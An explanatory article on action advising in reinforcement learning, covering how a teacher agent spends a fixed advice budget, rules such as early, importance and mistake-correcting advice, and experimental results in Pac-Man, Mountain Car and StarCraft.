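# Action advising under a fixed teacher budget in reinforcement learning

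## What is action advising, and why is the advice limited?

Action advising is a way to speed up reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trial and error. While the learning agent (the student) practises, another agent or a person (the teacher) occasionally suggests what the student should do next. The teacher can do this only a fixed number of times, called the advice budget, so much of the research is about when to give advice. Most experiments use games and simulations, such as Pac-Man, a small fight from the strategy game StarCraft, and Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley.

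### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each step, the agent observes the state $s$ of its environment. In Pac-Man, the state includes the positions of the player, the ghosts and the remaining pellets. The agent takes an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$, and the agent receives a numerical reward $r$. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A good policy earns a large total reward over the long run, which sometimes means giving up immediate reward.

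A common approach is to learn a Q-value for each pair of state and action: an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action in that state. Given accurate Q-values the policy is easy, since the agent just takes the action with the highest one. Learning then consists of correcting the estimates, and the Q-learning algorithm does so after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

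The bracketed term is the error in the old estimate, which is the difference between that estimate and a target made up of the reward just received plus the discounted best value in the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that error to correct, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the old estimate is 10, the reward is 2, the best next value is 20 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The target is 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20, so with $\alpha$ = 0.1 the estimate moves from 10 to 11. Sarsa, a similar algorithm used in many of the early advising experiments, replaces the best next value with the value of the action the agent actually takes next.

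In a small task, the Q-values fit in a table. Pac-Man has too many states for that, so agents describe each state by features, such as the distance to the nearest pellet, and learn one weight per feature. A single update then changes the estimates for many similar states.

An agent that always took the highest-valued action would never find out whether it was wrong about the others, so agents sometimes act at random. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) uses a 5% probability of a random action in its experiments. Learning this way works, but it is slow. A Pac-Man player that moves at random averages 250 points out of a possible 5,600, and a student agent needs 400 to 800 games to learn to play without a teacher. A teacher can reduce that number by advising the student on which actions to take.

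### One exchange, step by step

Torrey and Taylor start from a teacher that has already learned the task and whose policy no longer changes. The student is a beginner. Each step of practice then goes as follows:

1. The student reaches a state, and the teacher sees it too, possibly through different features.
2. The teacher either suggests the action it would take there itself or stays silent. A suggestion lowers the budget by one.
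3. The student takes the suggested action. If there is no suggestion, it chooses in its usual way.
4. The environment returns a reward and a new state, and the student applies its ordinary update.

*Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) formalizes the second step by letting the teacher choose either one of the student's actions or "no advice". When the budget reaches zero, the teacher can choose only "no advice". Like most early work, the paper assumes that the student always follows the advice.

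In the fourth step, the student learns from an advised action just as it would from one it chose itself. It tries the action, sees what happens and corrects its estimate, without copying the teacher's policy or assuming that the advice is good. If the advice was bad, the estimate falls, and the student will tend to drop that action. Torrey and Taylor therefore treat advice as a "particularly lucky" kind of exploration, and later work on students with deep neural networks, such as *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), treats it the same way.

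This is also why a student can outperform its teacher. Torrey and Taylor built Pac-Man agents with two different sets of features. Agents with one set scored about 2,600 points a game, and agents with the other scored about 3,800. When the weaker agents taught the stronger ones using the better advising rules, the students learned faster than they would have alone and eventually outscored their teachers.

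The student's learning algorithm affects how much advice helps. In the longer journal version of this work, *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014) found that advice helped Sarsa students more than Q-learning students. They think this is probably because Sarsa takes exploratory actions more into account. The update rules make that plausible. When the teacher advises an action, Sarsa uses that action's value to update its estimate for the previous step, whereas Q-learning uses the highest action value in the current state, whichever action the student takes.

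The teacher tells the student only which action to take, so the two need to share only a set of actions. They can run different algorithms and perceive the task differently. *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks* (Torrey and Taylor, 2012) gives the example of a factory robot that instructs a new robot from another manufacturer. A year later, Torrey and Taylor used the example of a game-playing agent that trains human players, who cannot load a set of Q-values.

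### What the budget counts

The main reason Torrey and Taylor give for not letting the teacher advise at every step is that human *students* have limited patience and attention, although all of their own students were programs. Later authors kept the budget but applied the argument to the teacher. Da Silva, Glatt and Costa, in *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point to a person's limited availability and attention. *Agents Teaching Agents*, a survey by da Silva, Warnell and colleagues (2020), adds that people find constant requests tedious.

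Communication is another reason. Bandwidth may be short, and a free-standing robot or a wireless sensor spends battery power on every message.

Another reason to limit advice is that too much of it may hamper the learner. According to da Silva and colleagues, Jeffery Clouse reached this conclusion in early work on learners that ask a teacher for help. A student with coarser features than its teacher may be unable to reproduce the teacher's policy unaided, and on each advised step it doesn't find out where its own choices lead. For a student with better features than its teacher, the advice at some point becomes worse than what the student would have done anyway. Taylor and colleagues found that weak Pac-Man teachers did best with strong students by spending the budget quickly, before the students surpassed them. Still, at the budgets they tried, none of their Pac-Man teachers left students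 worse off than learning alone.

Those budgets were small. Pac-Man teachers could give 1,000 suggestions, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Mountain Car teachers could give 100, fewer than the number of steps in one good run, and StarCraft teachers could give 50.

The budget limits only the number of suggestions the teacher gives. A teacher that saves its advice for the right moment has to look at every state until it has used its last suggestion, but this monitoring doesn't count against the budget. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues argue that such constant monitoring may be burdensome or unrealistic for a human teacher, and they measure the attention required separately. Messages from the student don't count either, even in one of the setups Torrey and Taylor tested, where the student announces every intended action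 in advance so that the teacher can correct mistakes. A fixed budget is therefore a fair model of a teacher who finds it burdensome to give advice, but a poor one if the main burden is having to watch the student.

A penalty for each question can also limit advice, without a hard cap. In *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Vandenhof studied a student that can ask a teacher for advice under such a penalty. Each question then only has to be worth its penalty, whereas under a cap, a suggestion has to be worth more now than at its best later use, and the teacher can't know what states are still to come.

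### From a learner that asks to a teacher with an allowance

Researchers studied agents that help each other learn long before anyone set a fixed budget for advice. A survey by Silva and Costa (2019) discusses a 1993 study by Tan, in which cooperating agents learned faster by sharing what they sensed, their successful episodes or their whole policies. All three methods required a lot of communication. *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (Clouse and Utgoff, 1992) appeared a year before Tan's study.

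The usual starting point for action advising is Clouse's (1996) doctoral thesis, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, in which the learner asks the teacher for advice when its confidence in a state is low. As Amir and colleagues describe the rule, the learner compares its Q-values for the available actions and asks if they are close together, because close values give little indication of which action is better. *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) explored another kind of advice, in which a person states general rules about the task instead of suggesting one action at a time.

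Torrey and Taylor moved control to the teacher in 2012. There was no fixed budget yet. Their baseline teacher gave advice with a probability $\psi$ that was the same in every state and shrank over time. Their own proposal made the probability depend on experience. Let $c_t(s)$ and $c_s(s)$ be the number of times that teacher and student, respectively, have made a real correction to their Q-values in state $s$. The teacher gives no advice in states it knows nothing about, and elsewhere advises with probability

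$$p(s) = \min\left(1 - \frac{c_s(s)}{c_t(s) + d},\ \psi\right)$$

where a larger $d$ makes the teacher slower to withdraw. With $d = 0$, a teacher with 50 corrections in a state and a student with 10 gives a probability of 0.8, or $\psi$ if that is lower. Once the student has 50 as well, the advice stops. The teachers in these experiments were deliberately mediocre, with only 20 episodes of training behind them. In a maze the new rule matched the baseline with about a hundredth of the advice, and in Mountain Car its students learned significantly faster.

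That first result suggests setting a budget, because if a hundredth of the advice works as well, most of it was unnecessary. The 2013 paper replaced the fading probability with a fixed allowance of $n$ suggestions. It also dropped the student's correction count, which a teacher has no obvious way of knowing when the student is a stranger's robot or a person. The teacher then had only its own Q-values and the student's visible behaviour to go on. Torrey and Taylor kept Clouse's use of the gap between Q-values, but computed it from the teacher's estimates, where a wide gap means that the choice of action matters.

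Amir and colleagues credit Clouse with the student-teacher framework, while da Silva and colleagues credit Torrey and Taylor. The advice budget dates from 2013 and has been a standard part of the framework since.

### How researchers measure success

When a teacher advises a student during training, the student's score partly reflects the teacher's skill. Torrey and Taylor therefore pause training every few episodes to run at least 30 evaluation episodes, in which the student gets no advice, takes no exploratory actions and does not learn. The learning curve plots the average score from each evaluation against the amount of training. Because learning is noisy, each published curve averages at least 30 students trained from scratch. For StarCraft, which runs much more slowly, Taylor and colleagues averaged only 15.

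Two numbers summarise a learning curve. Asymptotic performance is the level at which the curve flattens out after long training, and the area under the curve adds up performance over the whole of training. Torrey and Taylor did not expect advice to change asymptotic performance, because that depends mainly on the student's algorithm and features. They hoped advice would speed up learning, which they measured by the area under the curve.

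The percentage gain in area under the learning curve depends on the length of the run. Suppose two students both climb in a straight line from 0 to 2,600 points and stay there, but one takes 200 episodes and the other takes 600. The faster student's area is 29% larger over a run of 1,000 episodes, but only 2% larger over 10,000. Percentage gains from papers with different run lengths are therefore not comparable. The curve also comes only from evaluation episodes, so it doesn't reflect the disasters that advice prevents during practice, and preventing them might be the main reason to use advice with a real robot.

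A student's score can also rise while it learns the wrong behavior. In the StarCraft task, the student controls a soldier who loses 0.3 points per step, so wandering for the full 1,000 steps loses 300 points. Killing the enemy from behind cover scores about 20. Walking straight up to the enemy and dying scores about −15, which is poor but far better than wandering. Taylor and colleagues report that students of a badly trained teacher eventually outscored the teacher by learning to get killed quickly, and that discovering this strategy made the proper solution much harder to learn.

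### Why the starting Q-values matter

Torrey and Taylor found that a student's initial Q-values affect how much good advice can help. Optimistic initial values are higher than the actions' true values and fall with experience, while pessimistic ones are lower and rise.

For example, a state might have three actions that each end the episode immediately, with rewards of 10, 4 and 2, and the teacher advises the first. An optimistic student starts with an estimated value of 20 for each action. With a learning rate of 0.5, following the advice lowers the first action's estimate to 15, so the teacher has used some of its budget to give the best action the lowest estimate. On later visits, the student returns to that action only after trying both of the others. A pessimistic student starts with all three estimates at 0. Following the advice raises the first action's estimate to 5, so the student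 repeats that action until it explores a different one at random.

Whether a starting value is optimistic depends on the task. Zero is pessimistic in Pac-Man, where rewards are positive, but optimistic in Mountain Car, where the agent loses a point at every step.

Torrey and Taylor used pessimistic values in all their published experiments, as did Taylor and colleagues, so the gains they report are for students primed to repeat what worked. Neither paper gives figures for optimistic students. Pessimism also has a drawback in the example above. If the teacher had wrongly suggested the 4-point action, the pessimistic student would have stuck with it, while the optimistic student would soon have tried the other two and found the 10.

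## When should a teacher who sees every state give advice?

A teacher that watches every step can base its decision on its own Q-values, the student's current state and the student's behaviour so far. Torrey and Taylor proposed four rules for using that information, and Taylor and colleagues added a fifth. The rule with the best record is to correct the student's mistakes in states where a mistake loses a lot of reward, but it also requires the most cooperation from the student.

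### Five rules for spending the budget

A teacher applies its rule at every state $s$ the student reaches, until it has used up its budget of $n$ suggestions. Below, $\pi(s)$ is the action the teacher would take in $s$, $I(s)$ is the importance of $s$ according to the teacher's Q-values, and $t$ is a threshold that must be chosen in advance.

- Early advising: suggest $\pi(s)$ in every state, so that the budget runs out after the first $n$ states.
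- Alternating advice: suggest $\pi(s)$ in every $m$-th state, so that the budget lasts for about $nm$ states.
- Importance advising: suggest $\pi(s)$ if $I(s) \ge t$.
- Mistake correcting: the student announces the action $a$ it is about to take. Suggest $\pi(s)$ if $I(s) \ge t$ and $a \ne \pi(s)$.
- Predictive advising: do the same, but predict $a$ from the student's past behaviour.

The argument for early advising is that a beginner knows very little, so almost any suggestion will help. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019) give much the same reason in *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which applies the rule to teams of agents with deep neural networks. But early advice covers a narrow range of states. A Pac-Man teacher with 1,000 suggestions effectively plays half of one good game for the student and then never advises again. Taylor and colleagues added alternating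 advice to address this. If the teacher gives 50 suggestions, one every four steps, they are spread over 200 states, and between them the student explores on its own near the path the teacher would have taken.

Neither of these rules depends on the state of the game. Torrey and Taylor argue that advice should depend on it because a wrong move matters more in some states than in others. Pac-Man can safely turn either way in an empty corridor, but a wrong turn with a ghost close behind ends the game. The two researchers plotted the importance of each state over a typical game played by a trained agent and found periodic peaks. In Mountain Car, no single move wins or loses, but importance still rises and falls as the car rocks back and forth.

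The threshold $t$ also controls how fast the teacher uses its budget. At $t = 0$, importance advising is identical to early advising. As $t$ increases, the teacher waits longer between suggestions, and if $t$ is too high, it never uses most of its budget.

For predictive advising, Torrey and Taylor's teacher trained a classifier (a program that learns to sort cases into categories) after every episode, using that episode's states and actions. Training took about a second. Prediction is hard because the student keeps changing, acts at random 5% of the time and may base its choices on features the teacher can't see. If the teacher wrongly predicts a mistake, it wastes a suggestion. If it fails to predict a real one, it misses an opportunity that importance advising would have taken, so predictive advising can do worse than that simpler rule.

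### Measuring importance

Torrey and Taylor measure the importance of a state by the range of the teacher's Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Taylor and colleagues object that the range depends on only two of the values. It is the same whether the other actions are spread evenly or bunched near the top. They propose two alternatives that use every action. With $|A|$ actions and a mean Q-value of $\bar{Q}(s)$, these are the variance and the absolute deviation:

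$$I_V(s) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a \big(Q(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s)\big)^2 \qquad\qquad I_D(s) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a \big|Q(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s)\big|$$

The variance squares each difference, so it gives extra weight to extreme values, and its threshold is in squared units, which makes it harder to tune. The absolute deviation avoids both problems.

Here is an example with made-up numbers for three states with four actions each. The last column gives the average loss if the student picks an action at random instead of the best one.

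| Q-values | Range | Variance | Absolute deviation | Average loss from a random action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 0 | 100 | 1,875 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 100, 67, 33, 0 | 100 | about 1,395 | 33.5 | 50 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 1,875 | 37.5 | 75 |

The range is the same for all three states. The variance and the absolute deviation are both higher for the state with one bad action (100, 100, 100, 0) than for the evenly spread state (100, 67, 33, 0), although a random action loses only half as much in the state with one bad action. Both measures also give that state the same score as the state with one good action, where a beginner most needs advice, because swapping high and low values doesn't change their spread.

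The quantity in the last column, the highest Q-value minus the average, is how Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, define a critical state. Their purpose was different: they wanted to show people the moments that reveal most about whether to trust a robot. For advising, both their measure and the range are special cases of the loss to expect if the teacher stays silent:

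$$L(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \sum_a p(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)$$

Here $p(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the student would take action $a$ without advice. $L(s)$ equals the range if the student is certain to take the worst action, and equals the measure that Huang and colleagues use if the student picks at random. As *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* points out, using the range in importance advising therefore means assuming that the student will take the worst action. A real student usually does better than that, and its expected loss shrinks as it learns.

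All of these formulas also rely on the teacher's Q-values, which estimate the reward from taking an action and then continuing to play like the teacher. But a student that gets one suggestion then goes back to playing its own way. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* gives the example of a person who plays Pac-Man just trying to survive from moment to moment. A far-sighted teacher might suggest a move that pays off only as part of a longer plan, which the player then doesn't carry out. The mismatch is largest early in training, when the student most needs help.

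Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well the gap between the best and worst action indicates how much a state matters. In the Atari games Pong and Beamrider, they replaced one or more of a trained agent's actions with random ones and compared the average drop in reward with the gap at that moment. They calculated the gap from Q-values for one type of agent, and from the logarithms of action probabilities for another type that doesn't compute Q-values. The relationship was weak and noisy. For a Beamrider agent of the second type, up to four random actions often barely reduced the reward, even where the gap was largest. For a Pong agent that averaged over 20 points out of 21, the gap understated the importance of some situations, so a teacher can play very well and still misjudge which states matter.

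The gap is still useful for roughly identifying important states. Grushin and colleagues used it to estimate a safety margin, meaning how many random actions the agent could tolerate at each moment. In Beamrider, 47% of the agent's losses fell within the 5% of moments with the smallest margins. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) uses the variance without a teacher. Its learner explores less in states where its Q-values have a high variance, which improves learning in tasks with such critical states. Neither study involved advice, so they support the idea of state importance more than any particular rule for teaching.

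### Advice the student doesn't need

Advice is wasted if the student was about to take the suggested action anyway. The student gets the same reward, reaches the same next state and makes the same update, but the teacher has one fewer suggestion left to give.

The most important states aren't always the best places to advise. Suppose a wrong move next to a ghost loses 300 points, but the student already moves correctly there 95% of the time. At a certain junction, a wrong move loses only 60 points, but the student gets it wrong half the time. A suggestion saves an average of 15 points next to the ghost and 30 at the junction. With a threshold of 100, importance advising uses its budget next to the ghost and gives no advice at the junction. Mistake correcting with the same threshold also gives no advice at the junction, but next to the ghost it advises only in the 5% of cases where the student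 is about to make a wrong move, so each suggestion saves the full 300 points.

In this rule, a "mistake" is any action that differs from the teacher's. In the state with values 100, 100, 100 and 0, the student might announce an action worth 100 other than the one the teacher prefers. The state passes the importance test and the actions differ, so the teacher uses up a suggestion for no benefit. A stricter rule would compare the values of the two actions and advise only if $Q(s,\pi(s)) - Q(s,a) \ge t$. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses this difference to reward a teacher that learns when to advise. Neither rule helps if the student's choice is better than the teacher's.

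### Results in Pac-Man and Mountain Car

Torrey and Taylor tested early, importance, mistake-correcting and predictive advising on ten teacher-student pairings, with a budget of 1,000 suggestions in Pac-Man and 100 in Mountain Car. In the table below, "weak" Pac-Man agents use the lower-scoring of two feature sets (16 features) and "strong" agents use the higher-scoring one (7 features). In Mountain Car, agents divide the car's position and speed into either a coarse or a fine grid. Agents using either grid eventually learn to escape in about 150 steps, but learning takes around 100 episodes with the coarse grid and 300 with the fine one.

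A difference in area under the learning curve is called significant here if it passed a statistical test at the 5% level. The last column shows the exceptions, where the difference was not significant. All agents use Sarsa unless the table lists Q-learning.

| Teacher → student | Best threshold | Prediction accuracy | No significant difference between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man: weak → weak | 50 | 79% | mistake correcting, predictive |
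| Pac-Man: strong → strong | 200 | 86% | early, no advice |
| Pac-Man: weak (Q-learning) → weak | 20 | 80% | early, importance |
| Pac-Man: weak → weak (Q-learning) | 100 | 81% | mistake correcting, predictive |
| Pac-Man: strong → weak | 100 | 61% | (all differ) |
| Pac-Man: weak → strong | 250 | 86% | importance, early, no advice |
| Mountain Car: fine → fine | 175 | 45% | predictive, early |
| Mountain Car: coarse → coarse (both Q-learning) | 180 | 52% | predictive, early, no advice |
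| Mountain Car: coarse → fine | 120 | 59% | predictive, early |
| Mountain Car: fine → coarse | 175 | 44% | importance, predictive |

Mistake correcting did significantly better than early advising in all ten pairings, and better than importance advising in all six Pac-Man pairings. Importance advising beat early advising in eight of the ten, mostly by small margins. Early advising was no better than no advice in three pairings: the two Pac-Man pairings with a strong student and the Mountain Car pairing with Q-learning.

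The success of predictive advising depended heavily on how accurately the teacher predicted the student's actions. In Pac-Man, it beat importance advising in the five pairings where accuracy was 79% or more. When strong teachers predicted weak students, accuracy was 61% and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising. In Mountain Car, the teachers were right only 44% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three actions. Predictive advising never beat importance advising there, and in three of the four pairings it was indistinguishable from early advising.

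The predictions were probably poor because the teacher had too little data. A Mountain Car teacher had 1,024 or 2,048 features but only 150 to 500 examples from the latest episode to learn from, whereas the Pac-Man agents use 7 or 16 features. Adding examples from older episodes might not help, because the student's behavior has changed since then.

The accuracy that predictive advising needs depends on the student. In Pac-Man, 79% was enough for it to match mistake correcting with weak students, but 86% was not enough with strong students taught by strong teachers. Torrey and Taylor's explanation is that weak students benefit from nearly any schedule of advice, so a wasted or late suggestion hurts them less.

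The same difference appears in how long the best teachers took to spend their budgets. With weak Pac-Man students, they gave most of their advice within the first 10 episodes. When strong agents taught strong students, the best settings spread the advice over 20 episodes for importance advising, 60 for predictive advising and 100 for mistake correcting. In Mountain Car, the figures were about 10 episodes for students with a coarse grid and 20 for students with a fine one. Advising early is therefore a decent rule for students that learn a simple policy quickly, but it can be a bad one for students with more to learn.

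When weak teachers taught strong students, only mistake correcting and predictive advising helped, while importance advising did no better than giving no advice. The best threshold was 250, the highest in any pairing, so successful teachers intervened only when they judged the stakes to be very high and expected the student to choose a different action. It's plausible that a weak player still gives good advice in those moments, such as to avoid a ghost, even if it generally plays worse than the student eventually will. Torrey and Taylor didn't test this explanation.

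### Results in StarCraft

In their StarCraft fight, Taylor and colleagues repeated the comparison with a good teacher and a poor one. The good teacher averaged 16.2 points after 500 episodes of training, and the poor one averaged −10.7 after 200.

With the good teacher, every rule did significantly better than no advice. Early advising, alternating advice and importance advising (with a threshold of 24 for the range or 75 for the variance) did not differ significantly from one another. Mistake correcting beat all of them, whether it used the range (threshold 15) or the variance (threshold 45), and the two versions did not differ significantly.

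Fifteen students per curve is a small sample for such a noisy task, so this is weak evidence that importance makes no difference in StarCraft. Early advising may also do well because the soldier always starts from the same place, so the first 50 suggestions could guide it along a large part of the route to a safe firing position.

With the poor teacher, the ranking was similar, except that alternating advice did significantly worse. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a poor teacher has a greater need for a criterion for when to advise. That can't be the full explanation, because early advising also lacks one and still did well.

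They also compared the three importance measures in Pac-Man, using a weak Q-learning student. The results for the variance with a threshold of 9,000 and the absolute deviation with a threshold of 60 were not significantly different from those for the range with a threshold of 100, perhaps because all three measures pick out mostly the same states. The threshold mattered much more. With the range and a threshold of 250, the student did hardly better than with no advice.

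### How much of the gain comes from tuning?

Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher, spread evenly over that teacher's range of importance values, and reported the best one for each pairing. Early advising has no threshold and got only one attempt, so the comparison favours the other three rules.

Part of the problem is statistical. If importance advising were no better than early advising at any threshold, the best of ten independent results would still, by luck, be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. A single test at the 5% level has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring importance advising, but the chance that at least one of ten independent tests does so is $1 - 0.975^{10}$, or about 22%. The real figure is probably lower, since all ten comparisons share the same early-advising curve. Torrey and Taylor don't describe rerunning the winning threshold on fresh students,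 which would remove this bias. Still, this kind of luck should produce about two false wins in ten pairings, and importance advising won eight, so some of the advantage is very likely real, although the reported margins are probably too large.

The practical problem seems more serious. Testing ten thresholds on 30 students for 1,000 episodes each takes 300,000 games of Pac-Man, to help a student that could learn without a teacher in 400 to 800. That much testing would be fine if one threshold worked for every student, but in the table the same weak Sarsa teacher did best with a threshold of 50 for a weak Sarsa student, 100 for a weak Q-learning student and 250 for a strong student. The teacher isn't supposed to know which kind of student it has. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* raises the same objection, and adds that a teacher with a fixed threshold may use up its budget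 on early states that barely exceed the threshold, before the student reaches far more important ones.

That paper also reports a later Pac-Man test in which a strong teacher advises Sarsa students. The scores below are averages over 1,000 training episodes, and the number in brackets is the episode when the budget ran out.

| Rule | Weak student | Strong student |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake correcting | 2,086 (20) | 3,430 (240) |
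| Importance advising | 2,027 (10) | 3,162 (30) |
| Early advising | 1,910 (2) | 3,113 (2) |
| No advice | 1,485 | 3,080 |

For the weak student, early advising, which has nothing to tune, gained 425 points over no advice, almost four-fifths of the 542 gained by importance advising. For the strong student, neither rule was significantly better than no advice, but mistake correcting gained 350 points and was significantly better than everything else.

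Raising the threshold restricts advice to more important states, but it also spreads the advice over more episodes, and either change could explain the improvement. Torrey and Taylor did not compare importance advising with a teacher that gives the same number of suggestions over the same period in random states, which would separate the two effects.

In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating...*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) tested a different kind of adviser, a small language model that a student in simple grid worlds could ask for advice. The student estimated how much an answer would be worth and asked only if the estimate exceeded a set threshold. The study compared this method with asking at random times and with asking all the questions early, using the same number of questions, on two tasks and with two sizes of language model. The method beat random timing in only one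 of the four cases and was never significantly better than asking early. However, the advisers were poor (asking at every step made the student do worse than never asking), and the study didn't test importance advising.

Early advising also works very well for students with deep neural networks when the budget is small, and *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses it as the baseline for that reason. It probably works because good early experience, including some rewards, gives the network steadier targets to learn from. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) reports that with 5,000 suggestions in a grid world, early advising did reasonably well, while advice at random moments was no better than none. With much larger budgets, early advising became risky.

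### What mistake correcting requires

Mistake correcting did better than importance advising when Amir and colleagues tested it separately in Pac-Man, with students that had already practised alone for 100 episodes. After 200 episodes with a teacher, students whose teacher corrected important mistakes averaged 3,056 points, compared with 2,688 for the next best rule. It also beat a rule that corrects every mistake until the budget runs out, so waiting for a mistake and waiting for a state where that mistake does serious harm both seem to matter. However, this test used the same game and the same seven features as Torrey and Taylor, so it is weak evidence about other tasks. Amir and colleagues expect importance to be much less useful where the agent can easily undo its mistakes, as when a robot mapping new territory can turn back.

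Mistake correcting requires the student to announce every action before taking it, and wait for a possible correction, until the teacher's budget runs out. For the strong student in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, that took 240 episodes. A comparison at "1,000 suggestions each" therefore leaves out a lot of extra communication. Torrey and Taylor acknowledge this and present mistake correcting mainly as an upper bound on what a teacher could achieve. Two programs in a simulation may be able to exchange the extra messages easily. A person playing Pac-Man can't announce each move in advance, and a robot that has to react quickly may not have time to wait for a reply.

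Predictive advising avoids the announcements, but it works only if the teacher can predict the student well, which a human teacher may not be able to do. Amir and colleagues left the rule out of their experiments for that reason. Without announcements or good predictions, the teacher has to choose between importance advising and early advising. Importance advising is probably somewhat better if the threshold can be tuned on similar students. Early advising is safer for a single unfamiliar student and a small budget, since a badly chosen threshold can leave most of the budget unspent.

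## Should the teacher or the student start the exchange?

Mistake correcting has performed best of the rules described so far, but it requires the teacher to watch the student for a long time, and the advice budget doesn't limit that time. Amir and colleagues objected in 2016 that an autonomous agent that needs constant watching doesn't save anyone much work.

One solution is to let the student decide when the teacher should look. In Pac-Man tests, students that asked for advice needed far less of the teacher's attention but learned more slowly than students whose mistakes the teacher corrected. Combining the two approaches kept the faster learning but reduced the teacher's attention by only about a tenth.

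### Two measures of attention

The experiments set a budget for the teacher's advice but not for its attention. Amir and colleagues measured attention by the number of states the teacher had to assess, including those where it decided not to advise, and by how long the teaching lasted, up to the last state it had to assess.

For someone helping a self-driving car to improve, the number of states they must assess matters more than how long the teaching lasts. They are in the car for every trip anyway, so it makes little difference if the teaching takes months, but each look at the road interrupts something else. If giving advice means taking the wheel, the number of suggestions matters too, because each one interrupts them even more than a look. For an expert who visits a laboratory to train a robot, the duration matters more. The expert has set the time aside and watches the robot throughout,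 and would probably rather assess 5,000 states in one afternoon than 1,000 spread over a week.

Neither measure counts interruptions, so a thousand states in a row score the same as a thousand separate calls for attention. The person in the car would surely find the separate calls more disruptive.

### Rules for a student that asks

In student-initiated advising, the teacher looks only when the student asks. Amir and colleagues tested three rules for when to ask:

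- Ask Important: ask if the range of the student's own Q-values in the current state is above a threshold (50 in Pac-Man).
- Ask Uncertain: ask if that range is below a threshold (30 in Pac-Man).
- Ask Unfamiliar: ask if the state is unlike any the student has visited. The student finds the earlier state with the most similar features, and asks if the distance between the two is greater than average.

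Ask Uncertain is Clouse's rule from 1996. Ask Unfamiliar uses a measure that Chernova and Veloso applied in 2007 to an agent that learns by requesting demonstrations.

Under Ask Important, the student asks for advice when its Q-values in a state span a wide range, which may mean that a lot is at stake. Under Ask Uncertain, it asks when the range is narrow, which may mean that it can't tell which action is best.

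Ask Important can miss dangers the student doesn't know about, and Ask Uncertain can waste the teacher's attention on choices that don't matter. Suppose a student next to a ghost values running away at 400 points and walking into the ghost at 150. The range is 250, so Ask Important leads it to ask for help. A beginner that hasn't learned what ghosts do might value both moves at about 400, and then only Ask Uncertain would lead it to ask. In an empty corridor, where both directions are equally good, Ask Uncertain leads either student to ask needlessly.

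### Letting the teacher decide whether to answer

In jointly initiated advising, the student uses one of these rules to call for the teacher's attention, and the teacher then uses its own rule to decide whether to give advice. The teacher has better judgment than the student, whose Q-values are unreliable, but unlike the student it can't be present all the time.

After giving a suggestion, the teacher keeps watching until the student no longer needs advice, then stops until the next call. Amir and colleagues reasoned that a teacher already watching can judge the next few states better than the student can, and that it switches between tasks less often if it keeps watching. They also tried continued watching with purely student-initiated advising, where it made no significant difference.

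### Learning and attention in Pac-Man

The students in the main test had already practised alone for 100 games. When a student asked for advice, the teacher could also see which action the student intended to take.

Amir and colleagues don't give the size of the advice budget, but it was probably 1,000 suggestions. Torrey and Taylor used that budget for the same game, with the same features, learning settings and mistake-correcting threshold of 200. The budget also lasted about as long under mistake correcting, 90 episodes compared with 100 in Torrey and Taylor's study. The last column of the table assumes a budget of 1,000.

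| Rule | Average score after 200 episodes | States assessed | Episodes until the budget ran out | States assessed per suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake correcting | 3,056 | 72,382 | 90 | 72 |
| Ask Important, then mistake correcting | about the same | 64,711 | 140 | 65 |
| Ask Unfamiliar | 2,688 or less | 6,359 | under 40 | 6 |
| Early advising | 2,688 or less | 1,000 | 1 or 2 | 1 |

The attention figures for early advising follow from the rule and the assumed budget, because the teacher gives advice in every state it assesses and an average game lasted about 800 steps.

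All three student-initiated rules, including Ask Unfamiliar, which needed the most attention, cut the number of states requiring the teacher's attention by more than 90% compared with mistake correcting. However, their students scored at least 367 points less after 200 episodes. Amir and colleagues attribute the gap to the teacher's knowledge. When a ghost is nearby and a power pellet (a large pellet that makes ghosts edible for a short time) is ahead, a wrong move can end the game and a right one can earn a lot of points. A trained teacher's Q-values reflect this, but the student may not have learned it yet.

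None of the student-initiated rules produced significantly better learning than early advising, which needs the fewest states possible for a given budget and finishes first. All the rules that Amir and colleagues tested at this stage did better than no advice, but apart from mistake correcting, no two of them differed significantly from each other. This test therefore gives little reason to let the student ask for advice if the teacher could simply advise at the start.

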